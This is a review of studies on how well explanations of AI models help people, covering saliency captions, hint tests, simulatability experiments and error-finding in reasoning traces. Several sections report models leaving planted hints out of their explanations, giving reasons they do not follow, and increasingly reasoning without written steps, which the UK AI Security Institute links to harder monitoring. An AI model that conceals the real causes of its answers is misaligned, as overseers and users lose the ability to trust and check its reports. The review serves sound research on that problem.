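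In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared captions with ordinary highlights. They used BERT models that classified film reviews and news articles, and scored each word's importance to the classification with integrated gradients. Some captions filled fixed templates with the highest-scoring words and phrases, while GPT-3.5 wrote others from a list of words and scores. Ten people with training in computational linguistics saw a text with one type of explanation, guessed the model's classification, and rated how helpful and easy to understand the explanation was.

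The participants found both kinds of caption easier to understand than highlights. They rated the GPT-3.5 captions highest by far and guessed the model's classification most accurately with them. But they guessed correctly about 91% of the time even with ordinary highlights, so there was little room for improvement.

Feldhus and colleagues found that the GPT-3.5 captions were more popular than the template captions but less faithful to the scores. In one example, GPT-3.5 listed "group" and "growth" among the important words for classifying an article as business news, although they had two of the lowest scores. Both words suit a business article, so a reader would have no reason to doubt the caption. GPT-3.5 also added associations and common-sense reasoning that had no basis in the scores. Participants especially liked these additions, which may have helped them guess the classification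 from the text itself. The template captions couldn't invent anything, but people found them less helpful.

Later models may report scores more accurately, but lay users need evidence of that. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built a tool in which a language model writes captions for highlights. The model is instructed to describe the scores and not to offer its own reasons. They tested the tool with 20 people before adding the captions, so the reported ratings do not cover the captions.

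In the largest experiment on captions, *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people online in August 2026 and showed them seven explanation displays. One was a highlighted biography from which a model had predicted the person's job. The others were charts and an image, on subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each display twice, once with a caption and once without, and the researchers varied which version came first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the captions from an image of each display and some background information.

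After each display, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted the model's prediction.

| | Without caption | With caption | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding, all displays | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Perceived trust, all displays | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Both gains were statistically significant. They were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check and in an earlier group of 63 people who saw captions from the older model GPT-4o. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

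The highlighted biography showed the smallest gains, 0.19 points for understanding and 0.14 for trust, and the gain in trust was not significant. It had the highest ratings for understanding of all seven displays, so people may have felt that coloured words needed no caption. The differences between displays could also be due to chance, and only one of the seven displays was a text, so the study provides little evidence about highlights in particular.

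### Perceived understanding and scored tests

Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood anything, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding caption could create an "illusion" of understanding. Participants whose sense of understanding rose most also gained the most trust, and almost none of the trust gain remained once the researchers accounted for that rise. We would expect this result whether people had learned how to read the displays or fluent text had merely made them feel better informed.

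The content of the captions is another reason for caution, because it could increase trust without helping anyone read the image. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to end each caption with how the display helps real users and to include any known improvements in accuracy. The circuit board caption stated that such displays had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Although the captions had six parts, participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with captions, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people may have skimmed the captions, or read them instead of studying the display.

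People's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence that they understood, because they can't notice a misreading that feels right and could rate a wrong caption as highly as a correct one. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists were confident that they understood their charts but overlooked most of the planted problems. Such ratings are still useful for finding displays that put people off. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), for example, lay users found SHAP charts easier to understand with text adapted to their background, whereas doctors rated all versions highly and wanted the text to be short.

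In a scored test, the researchers know the correct answers and the participants don't. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes such a test for image classification. Participants see three models that classify the same five images identically but have different explanations, and must choose the model that is most accurate on new images. Since the classifications are identical, participants who can't interpret the explanations have to guess.

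Other researchers have measured both how well people understand explanations and how easy they find them. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) scored how accurately 316 people interpreted charts about credit applications and asked them separately how easy the charts were to understand. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students answered multiple-choice questions about three displays of a language model's workings. They gave the attribution heatmap the study's lowest rating for ease of use. Students with more experience of language models did not score significantly better on the questions, though 18 students are too few to rule out a difference.

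Researchers could easily build a similar test for captions from Truss and colleagues' existing materials. They could give some participants a caption that names the wrong words in the biography, as GPT-3.5 did with "group" and "growth", and ask everyone which words had the highest scores. If people with the wrong caption rated their understanding of the model just as highly, the rating would not be measuring understanding. The same participants could also judge predictions that are sometimes wrong, to test whether the extra trust from a caption leads them to accept more errors.

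## Tests of whether self-explanations let people predict the model

Participants in Feldhus and colleagues' study especially liked the reasons that GPT-3.5 added to its captions on its own. A self-explanation consists entirely of such reasons. When a user asks a chatbot why it answered "Canberra", the model writes a few fluent sentences, and there is no list of scores to check them against.

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to test whether a model's self-explanations match its behaviour. In a hint test, they add a hint to the prompt that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In a simulatability experiment, they ask people to predict the model's answer to a new question, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer.

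### Hint tests

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to a multiple-choice question about Australia's capital. An experimenter asks again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is Sydney. If the model now picks Sydney, the experimenter can be almost certain that the added sentence caused the change, because they changed nothing else in the prompt. A faithful explanation should therefore mention the professor. An explanation that cites only Sydney's size and importance omits the real cause.

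Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they suggested an answer in the prompt or arranged the worked examples so that the correct options followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their explanations didn't mention it.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so a long trace can still be incomplete.

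Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 exam-style questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young then looked only at the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The table covers the five hints that add text. The sixth, which reordered the options, rarely changed an answer.

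| What the prompt adds | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
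| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All cases | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is probably the closest of these hints to everyday use, where people often include their own guess in a question. Whether the models' traces count as faithful about it depends on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach the answer. The phrase search counted any reference to what the professor believed, even if the trace went on to give other reasons, and the three models were used only when the search found nothing.

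The rate also varied widely between models. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, it was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and model size hardly predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the figure in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. We should therefore not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

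For lay users, the difference between the trace and the final text may matter more. Young searched the traces and final texts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final texts. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a user who read only that model's final texts would not have learned about the hint. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to explain it, so some of the final texts may have been too short to mention the hint.

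### What hint tests miss

Passing a hint test shows only that the explanation includes one planted cause, and the rest could still be wrong. Failing is stronger evidence, but Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model's answer can change for trivial reasons, such as a missing comma, or from one run to the next. Young limited this problem by removing randomness from the models' word choice and counting only switches to the hinted answer.

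The tests also work only if models follow the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models do so less often as they improve, so the tests reveal less and less about the best ones. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The problem does not yet affect every model, since those in Young's study still followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average.

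Because a trace comes before the answer, researchers can also edit the trace and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. According to Young, they found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. The model was using its written steps in some tasks but would have given much the same answer without them in others.

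*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Apart from the closing statement of what the answer was based on, these texts were 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer, although two of the other models had too few such cases to judge. A reader who saw only the reasoning steps often could not have told which answer they led to.

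Sometimes there may be no steps to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, a finding also covered in 凤凰网科技's news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

### How a simulatability experiment works

Simulatability experiments don't require the model to fall for anything. They start from the idea that someone who knows the real reason for an answer should be able to predict related answers. Suppose a model answers "no" to the question "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" The experiment then has four steps:

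1. A participant sees the question and the answer, but no explanation.
2. The researchers alter the question, for example to "Could a cheetah outrun a cyclist?", and the participant predicts what the model will answer.
3. The participant sees the model's explanation of its first answer, perhaps that a car's top speed is higher than a cheetah's, and predicts again.
4. The researchers put the altered question to the model and score both predictions.

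A participant who sees only the "no" has to guess why the model gave it. The model may have based its answer on top speed, or on how soon a cheetah tires (after a few hundred metres), in which case it might answer "no" for the cyclist too. The explanation cites top speed, which suggests the model will answer "yes" for the cyclist. The explanation has helped if the model does answer "yes", but has misled the participant if the model answers "no", however sensible the explanation sounded. The participant's task is to predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

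The result depends heavily on how the researchers alter the question. If they change "car" to "sports car", nearly everyone will predict another "no" without any help. The altered question can also be too different from the original. Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which a model outputs the explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. The altered question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a participant needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer would not include.

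An early study of this kind, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), found that explanations from the leading models of the time often misled people about how the model would behave. An explanation's plausibility was unrelated to how well it helped people predict the model's behavior. The study concluded that training models to write explanations people like may not make those explanations more informative.

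### A study with 28 participants

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a simulatability experiment with 28 volunteers. All were students, and most used language models frequently, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. The experiment used 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, each with seven altered versions. In the first phase, participants saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer. Each time, they predicted whether GPT-4 would answer "yes" or "no" to the altered question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and briefly described how they had decided.

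With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Random guessing would give 50%. The table shows accuracy for each type of altered question. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions of each type.

| How the question was altered | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added facts as context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
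| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Reversed an assumption ("If there were no king of France but a president…") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Changed a word of degree ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Rewritten freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Rewritten freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Rewritten freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

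Explanations made the least difference for questions that language models had rewritten freely, and GPT-4's answers to these were also among the hardest to predict. When the altered question reversed an assumption, participants did worse than chance even with an explanation, so they must often have had a definite but wrong idea of how GPT-4 would respond.

Hong and Roth write that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models. The table doesn't support "consistently", since one type of question showed no change and another a small decline. Elsewhere they describe the human gains more cautiously, as modest and uneven. They also count participants' increased confidence as a benefit, but it rose by more than a quarter of the scale while participants made only one more correct prediction in every 50. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations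 may give users "unjustified confidence", and this result looks much like that, whether or not GPT-4's explanations were faithful.

The sample is too small to establish that explanations improved accuracy. Treating the roughly 700 predictions in each phase as independent gives a rough margin of error of 5 percentage points for the overall change, so the true effect could be anywhere from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 points. For a single type of question the margin is well over 10 points, so the ranking in the table may be due to chance. The study does make it unlikely that accuracy rose as much as confidence.

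Another weakness is that participants always made predictions without explanations first, and no group did the second phase without explanations. Practice may account for some of the extra confidence, and perhaps some of the extra accuracy.

The participants' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a US programme that provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. This worked because the rule in the explanation also applied to the new question. Another participant had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but the altered question changed the conditions, and the explanation did not indicate what would follow. In a third case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded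 that the model would call police work dangerous, which Hong and Roth cite as an example of a persuasive detail leading people away from a correct prediction.

### Predictions by other language models

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. However, the models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, the weaker model attempted 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. Most of the apparent gain came from guessing more often, which resembles the increased confidence of the human participants.

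Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test, covering 18 models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They gave each model real records from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models, rather than people, then predicted each original model's judgement on a record that differed in no more than two features, such as a patient's age.

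Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model they were predicting. Because there is less room for improvement when predictions are already good, the researchers also calculated the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the result is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants, but the questions and models differed too much for a close comparison. On the questions from Hong and Roth's study, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with a model as the predictor are therefore weak evidence of how much lay users would gain.

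The researchers next replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Predictions became slightly worse. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Google's Gemma 3. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But about nine tenths of the benefit was available from a model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining. Most of what the predictors learned was apparently a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model could supply equally well.

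Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who read only the first explanation would have learned a clear principle that the model did not follow. Moral dilemmas had the lowest score of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes.

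### Reasoning that leads other models to the same answer

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, also passed reasoning from one model to another, but did so to measure how often the models agreed. They took one model's reasoning for a medical calculation, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models in place of their own. Agreement rose from 25% with no reasoning to as much as 66% with shared reasoning.

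Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning from four set-ups, two with a single model and two with several models writing together. The researchers rated how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed from them and how confident they were that they had understood. Set-ups that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and agreement was more closely related to the ratings than accuracy was. This pattern is tentative because there were only four set-ups, and Pal and colleagues advise caution.

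Even if the pattern holds, the experiment does not measure faithfulness, because it tests how a text affects its readers, human or machine, and not how the model that wrote it reached its answer. The written-out multiplication for 5! in Agarwal and colleagues' example would lead any other model to 120, and people would probably rate it as very clear, even if the model that wrote it had only memorised the number. Shared reasoning also led models to agree on wrong answers. Both the ratings and the agreement seem to reflect how easy an argument is to follow, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

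### Explanations as arguments to check

A user who only wants to know whether an answer is right may not need a faithful explanation. Suppose the model picks Sydney because of the professor's opinion in the prompt, but writes that Sydney is the seat of the federal parliament. The explanation omits the professor's influence, but the user can look up the claim about parliament and find that it is false. That is more useful here than an accurate report that the model followed the prompt's suggestion, which would give the user a reason to doubt the answer but not the name of the capital.

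Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest designing systems around this use. A medical model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would evaluate the evidence, so how the model came to write it would matter less. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite research in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which one of the cited papers calls "adversarial helpfulness". An argument therefore protects users only if they check it, and experiments on error-finding and fact-checking test whether they do.

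The approach also requires something to check. One task in Mayne and colleagues' study was to predict whether an employee would soon leave a company. If a model answers "yes" and gives low pay as its reason, a manager can confirm that the pay is low, but not that the employee will leave. The manager also can't tell from the explanation whether the model would have answered differently for a man with the same job and salary. To find out, someone has to change the employee's sex in the prompt and run the model again.

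## Experiments on finding errors in displayed reasoning

A user who reads a reasoning trace might catch a mistake that isn't visible in the answer alone. Three recent experiments tested how often people do. In each, researchers inserted an error into reasoning that had no known errors, then asked people whether anything was wrong.

### Inserting a known error

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used school mathematics problems such as this one. A bathroom has 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. What is its area in square feet? A correct trace might read:

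1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
2. 60 inches is 5 feet.
3. 120 inches is 10 feet.
4. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

To make a flawed version, a researcher could change step 3 to "120 inches is 12 feet" and the area to 60. A participant who says this version contains an error has detected it, and one who picks step 3 has also located it. Reporting an error in the original version is a false alarm. Researchers need to count false alarms because a participant who distrusts everything would detect every error but also reject every correct answer.

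A model's own mistakes are harder to use than inserted errors, because one trace may contain several and the mistakes in one layout may be easier to find than those in another. With inserted errors, however, participants know they are supposed to look for mistakes, which ordinary users may not do. The method also tests the trace only as an argument, not whether it matches the model's actual calculation.

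### Plain text and three interactive layouts

Zhou and colleagues used 450 flawed and 50 correct solutions, each with four to seven steps. The errors were of nine kinds, including wrong calculations, missing steps and invented facts. The analysis covers 125 undergraduates from two US universities, who each checked ten solutions in one of four layouts:

- **Plain text** shows the problem, the steps as ordinary paragraphs and the answer.
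- **Stepwise text** shows one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- **Program-like steps** turn each step into a line of simplified code. The user can run through the lines and watch the values change, as a programmer does when looking for a bug.
- **A graph** shows each quantity as a box and each operation as a link between boxes, and the user moves through it step by step.

The three interactive layouts also kept the problem visible beside the solution, listed its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. Plain text had none of these features.

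| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepwise text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students judged solutions and located errors significantly better with each interactive layout than with plain text. The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly in how many solutions students judged correctly, so the study doesn't establish that a graph is better than stepwise text. The differences in time could also be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for judgement, location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake. However, the separate comparisons between layouts have different values and support the gains in accuracy.

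The first column is less informative than it looks because nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who always pressed "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little information about false alarms. The location scores are better evidence, since guessing among four to seven steps would rarely succeed, and they show a larger advantage for the interactive layouts.

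It is less clear which feature helped. A list of the problem's numbers makes it easier to notice when a step miscopies one, whether the steps appear as text, code or a graph. To separate the effects of the list and colours from that of the format, researchers would have to add both to plain text.

### Six static layouts

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six layouts without interactive features. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems, with a different prompt for each layout. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six layouts in random order. Some versions contained an inserted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and the others were correct.

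At the end, participants chose the layout they had found most helpful overall. Five saw no difference.

| Layout | Wrong step located | False alarms | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 people |
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 people |
| Several attempts and how far they agree | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 people |
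| A plan followed by its execution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 people |
| A series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 people |
| A general template applied to the problem | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 people |

Plain text had the best results in both columns. The most popular layout, a plan followed by its execution, had one of the lowest location rates and more than twice as many false alarms as plain text. Breaking the problem into smaller questions helped people locate nearly as many errors as plain text did, but this layout had the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer layouts that don't help them check the reasoning.

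The location rates leave out flawed traces in which the participant didn't pick any step. If we count those as failures, plain text falls to 21 of 24 (88%), the smaller questions to 19 of 26 (73%) and the plan to 12 of 24 (50%). Plain text still leads, and its lead over the smaller questions grows.

The false alarm rates are much weaker evidence. Plain text and the smaller questions differ by only three judgements, and the count includes people who answered "I cannot determine" without marking any step as wrong.

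If we treat the judgements as independent, the difference between plain text and the plan in how often readers located the error is too large to be chance. But each of these two figures comes from only six different flawed traces, since the researchers inserted errors into three arithmetic and three logic problems for each layout. One or two awkwardly placed errors could have lowered the plan's score considerably. There is some sign of this, since none of the 12 people who located the error in a plan layout identified its type correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. A mistake in a plan may also reappear when the model carries the plan out, which would give readers two reasonable places to point to.

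The gap between popularity and performance is also narrower than it first seems, because the plan was only two votes more popular than plain text. When asked which layout made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 people chose plain text and 6 chose the plan, so they were partly aware of what helped them find errors. But their confidence was misplaced, as 16 said the plan had made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning and only 4 said this of plain text.

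### Does structure help?

Zhou and colleagues found that plain text was the worst of their layouts, while Lim and colleagues found that it was the best of theirs. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies used "plain" to mean different things. Zhou and colleagues' plain text was a page of paragraphs. Lim and colleagues divided every layout, including the plain one, into separate steps, and participants selected the faulty step from a list. Their plain layout therefore had some of the features that Zhou and colleagues had added to make stepwise text.

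"Structure" also meant different things in the two studies. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same solution in four ways, so their graph contained no extra reasoning to check. Lim and colleagues generated a new solution for each layout, and the layouts differed in wording, length and detail. A plan or a general template gives readers more text to check for errors.

Several other differences make the percentages hard to compare:

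| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | School mathematics | School mathematics, factual questions, logic |
| Interactive features | Yes, except in plain text | No |
| Kinds of inserted error | Nine | Two |
| Share of traces with an error | 90% | About half |
| Layouts per person | One | Six, all for the same problem |
| Flawed traces judged per layout | About 280 | 24 to 46 |

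Showing participants all six layouts for one problem probably made Lim and colleagues' test easier, because someone who has already seen a correct version knows what the answer should be and can look for the step that departs from it. A chatbot user normally sees only one trace. In every layout, participants flagged more than nine in ten flawed traces, but they had difficulty finding the step that contained the error.

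Zhou and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they collected many more judgements, covered a wider range of errors, and kept the solution the same across layouts. The two studies are compatible if the benefit comes from dividing the reasoning into short steps and keeping the facts of the problem in view. Neither study offers much support for adding a plan or template that the reader must also check.

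### Missing steps, disagreement and confident wording

Layout is only one influence on whether people notice an error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) kept the layout fixed and varied the kind of error, the final verdict and the tone. They showed each of 800 US crowd workers one image of a social situation, with an AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

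The reasoning either had no known errors or had one of three faults: it skipped an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset that supplied the situations. The table shows how many participants reported an error.

| Inserted error | All participants | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
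| None (false alarms) | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Participants overlooked missing steps far more often than contradictions or invented details. Those two faults are visible on the page, whereas readers notice a missing step only if they think of it themselves. Some participants may also have noticed the gap but considered the step too obvious to mention, which wouldn't be a failure to read carefully. When GPT-5.2 examined reasoning from six models, missing steps were the most common of the three faults, so people may be worst at noticing the kind of error they encounter most often.

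People reported many more errors when the verdict did not match the label, but false alarms rose by about as much as detection did. Reports of contradictions exceeded false alarms by 51 points when the verdict matched and by 55 when it did not. For missing steps, the margins were 27 and 21. Disagreeing with the verdict seems to have made people readier to report an error without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Some of the false alarms may also have been reasonable, because a reader who is sure that the verdict is wrong can infer that the reasoning contains an error.

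Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), and both were lower among people who had reported an error. Participants who missed an inserted error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for error-free reasoning, while those who noticed one rated it at 1.99. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations can't show that agreement makes people careless. Finding an error may instead have lowered the ratings, as in Pafla and colleagues' study of highlights.

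The researchers made traces sound cautious by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident by adding words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cautious traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Tone did not significantly affect agreement or trust, so readers of confident text may check less without feeling more convinced. However, these averages appear to include error-free traces, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms.

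Participants reported only whether there was an error, not where it was. Some people who answered yes may have objected to a different sentence from the one the researchers had changed, so the true detection rates could be lower than those in the table.

Park and colleagues also asked AI models to check the reasoning. A model detected 31% of missing steps when asked the same general question as the human participants, and 79% when given a description of the three kinds of error to look for, with no increase in false alarms. An interface could give users a similar description, but the researchers did not test this with people.

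### Students, lay users and harder problems

Park and colleagues' crowd workers are closer to typical lay users than the participants in the two layout studies. Zhou and colleagues recruited undergraduates through class announcements, all of whom had taken mathematics beyond high school. Lim and colleagues' participants were students in courses that one of the researchers taught, and 13 of the 64 who began the study did not finish it. Students are used to checking worked solutions, and their teachers often reward them for finding mistakes.

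The larger limitation is that these students could have solved many of the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues' questions were written for children in grades 3 to 8. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking differs from solving, just as reviewing code differs from writing it. That is partly true, but a student who doubts a step can redo the calculation in seconds, whereas people often ask a chatbot because they can't work out the answer. The studies with students are therefore better evidence about which layout makes checking easier than about how many errors lay users would find.

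In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that most participants could not solve. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, so participants only had to judge whether each answer was right, not locate a faulty step.

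### Full traces and shortened summaries

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full trace. Palod and colleagues compared the two, using GPT-4o-mini to summarise DeepSeek-R1's traces. These summaries only approximate what commercial assistants display. They tested each display with 25 participants.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
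|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

No group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but they accepted wrong answers at the same rate. The table therefore doesn't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. More seriously, neither the trace nor the summary did much to reduce over-reliance, and people still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

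Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than roughly 14 points could easily be due to chance. The summary's rates all differ from those of the other two displays by less than that. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment whether companies help or harm users by shortening the trace.

Participants also said that 56.5% of the full traces and 64.0% of the summaries had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although only about 56% of the answers they accepted were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged 67% of answers correctly, compared with 56% when they found it helpful. A confusing trace can be a useful warning if the problem was hard for the model. Pafla and colleagues suggested much the same about unconvincing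 highlights.

### Long traces and editable displays

The traces in the two layout studies had about four to seven steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) present a tool for traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. Before designing it, they surveyed nine experienced users, who described such traces as too long and repetitive. Several could not connect conclusions to their premises because the model had corrected itself or changed direction. A layout that works for five steps may not be enough for such traces.

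Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, searches for errors before the user starts reading. It checks factual claims against web sources, uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises, and marks suspicious steps on a diagram. It also flags claims when it finds no sources or the sources conflict, so the user has to decide which warnings are real. The researchers interviewed 16 users and report that the tool helped those users find faulty steps and their causes.

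Other designers let users change the reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) built Hippo, which turns a trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit or delete parts of the tree, and the model then writes its answer from the edited version. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable plain-text trace to consider everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over their parents' finances.

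On a seven-point scale, Hippo raised participants' average sense of control from 4.19 to 5.75 and their awareness of the assumptions in the reasoning from 4.69 to 6.25. The dilemmas in the study have no right answer, so it could not test whether people caught more errors. Participants rarely edited anything unless Hippo paused and prompted them with a question. One participant said of plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Before the study, 11 of the 16 participants had rarely or never read a model's reasoning, which suggests that many errors go unnoticed because people don't read the reasoning.

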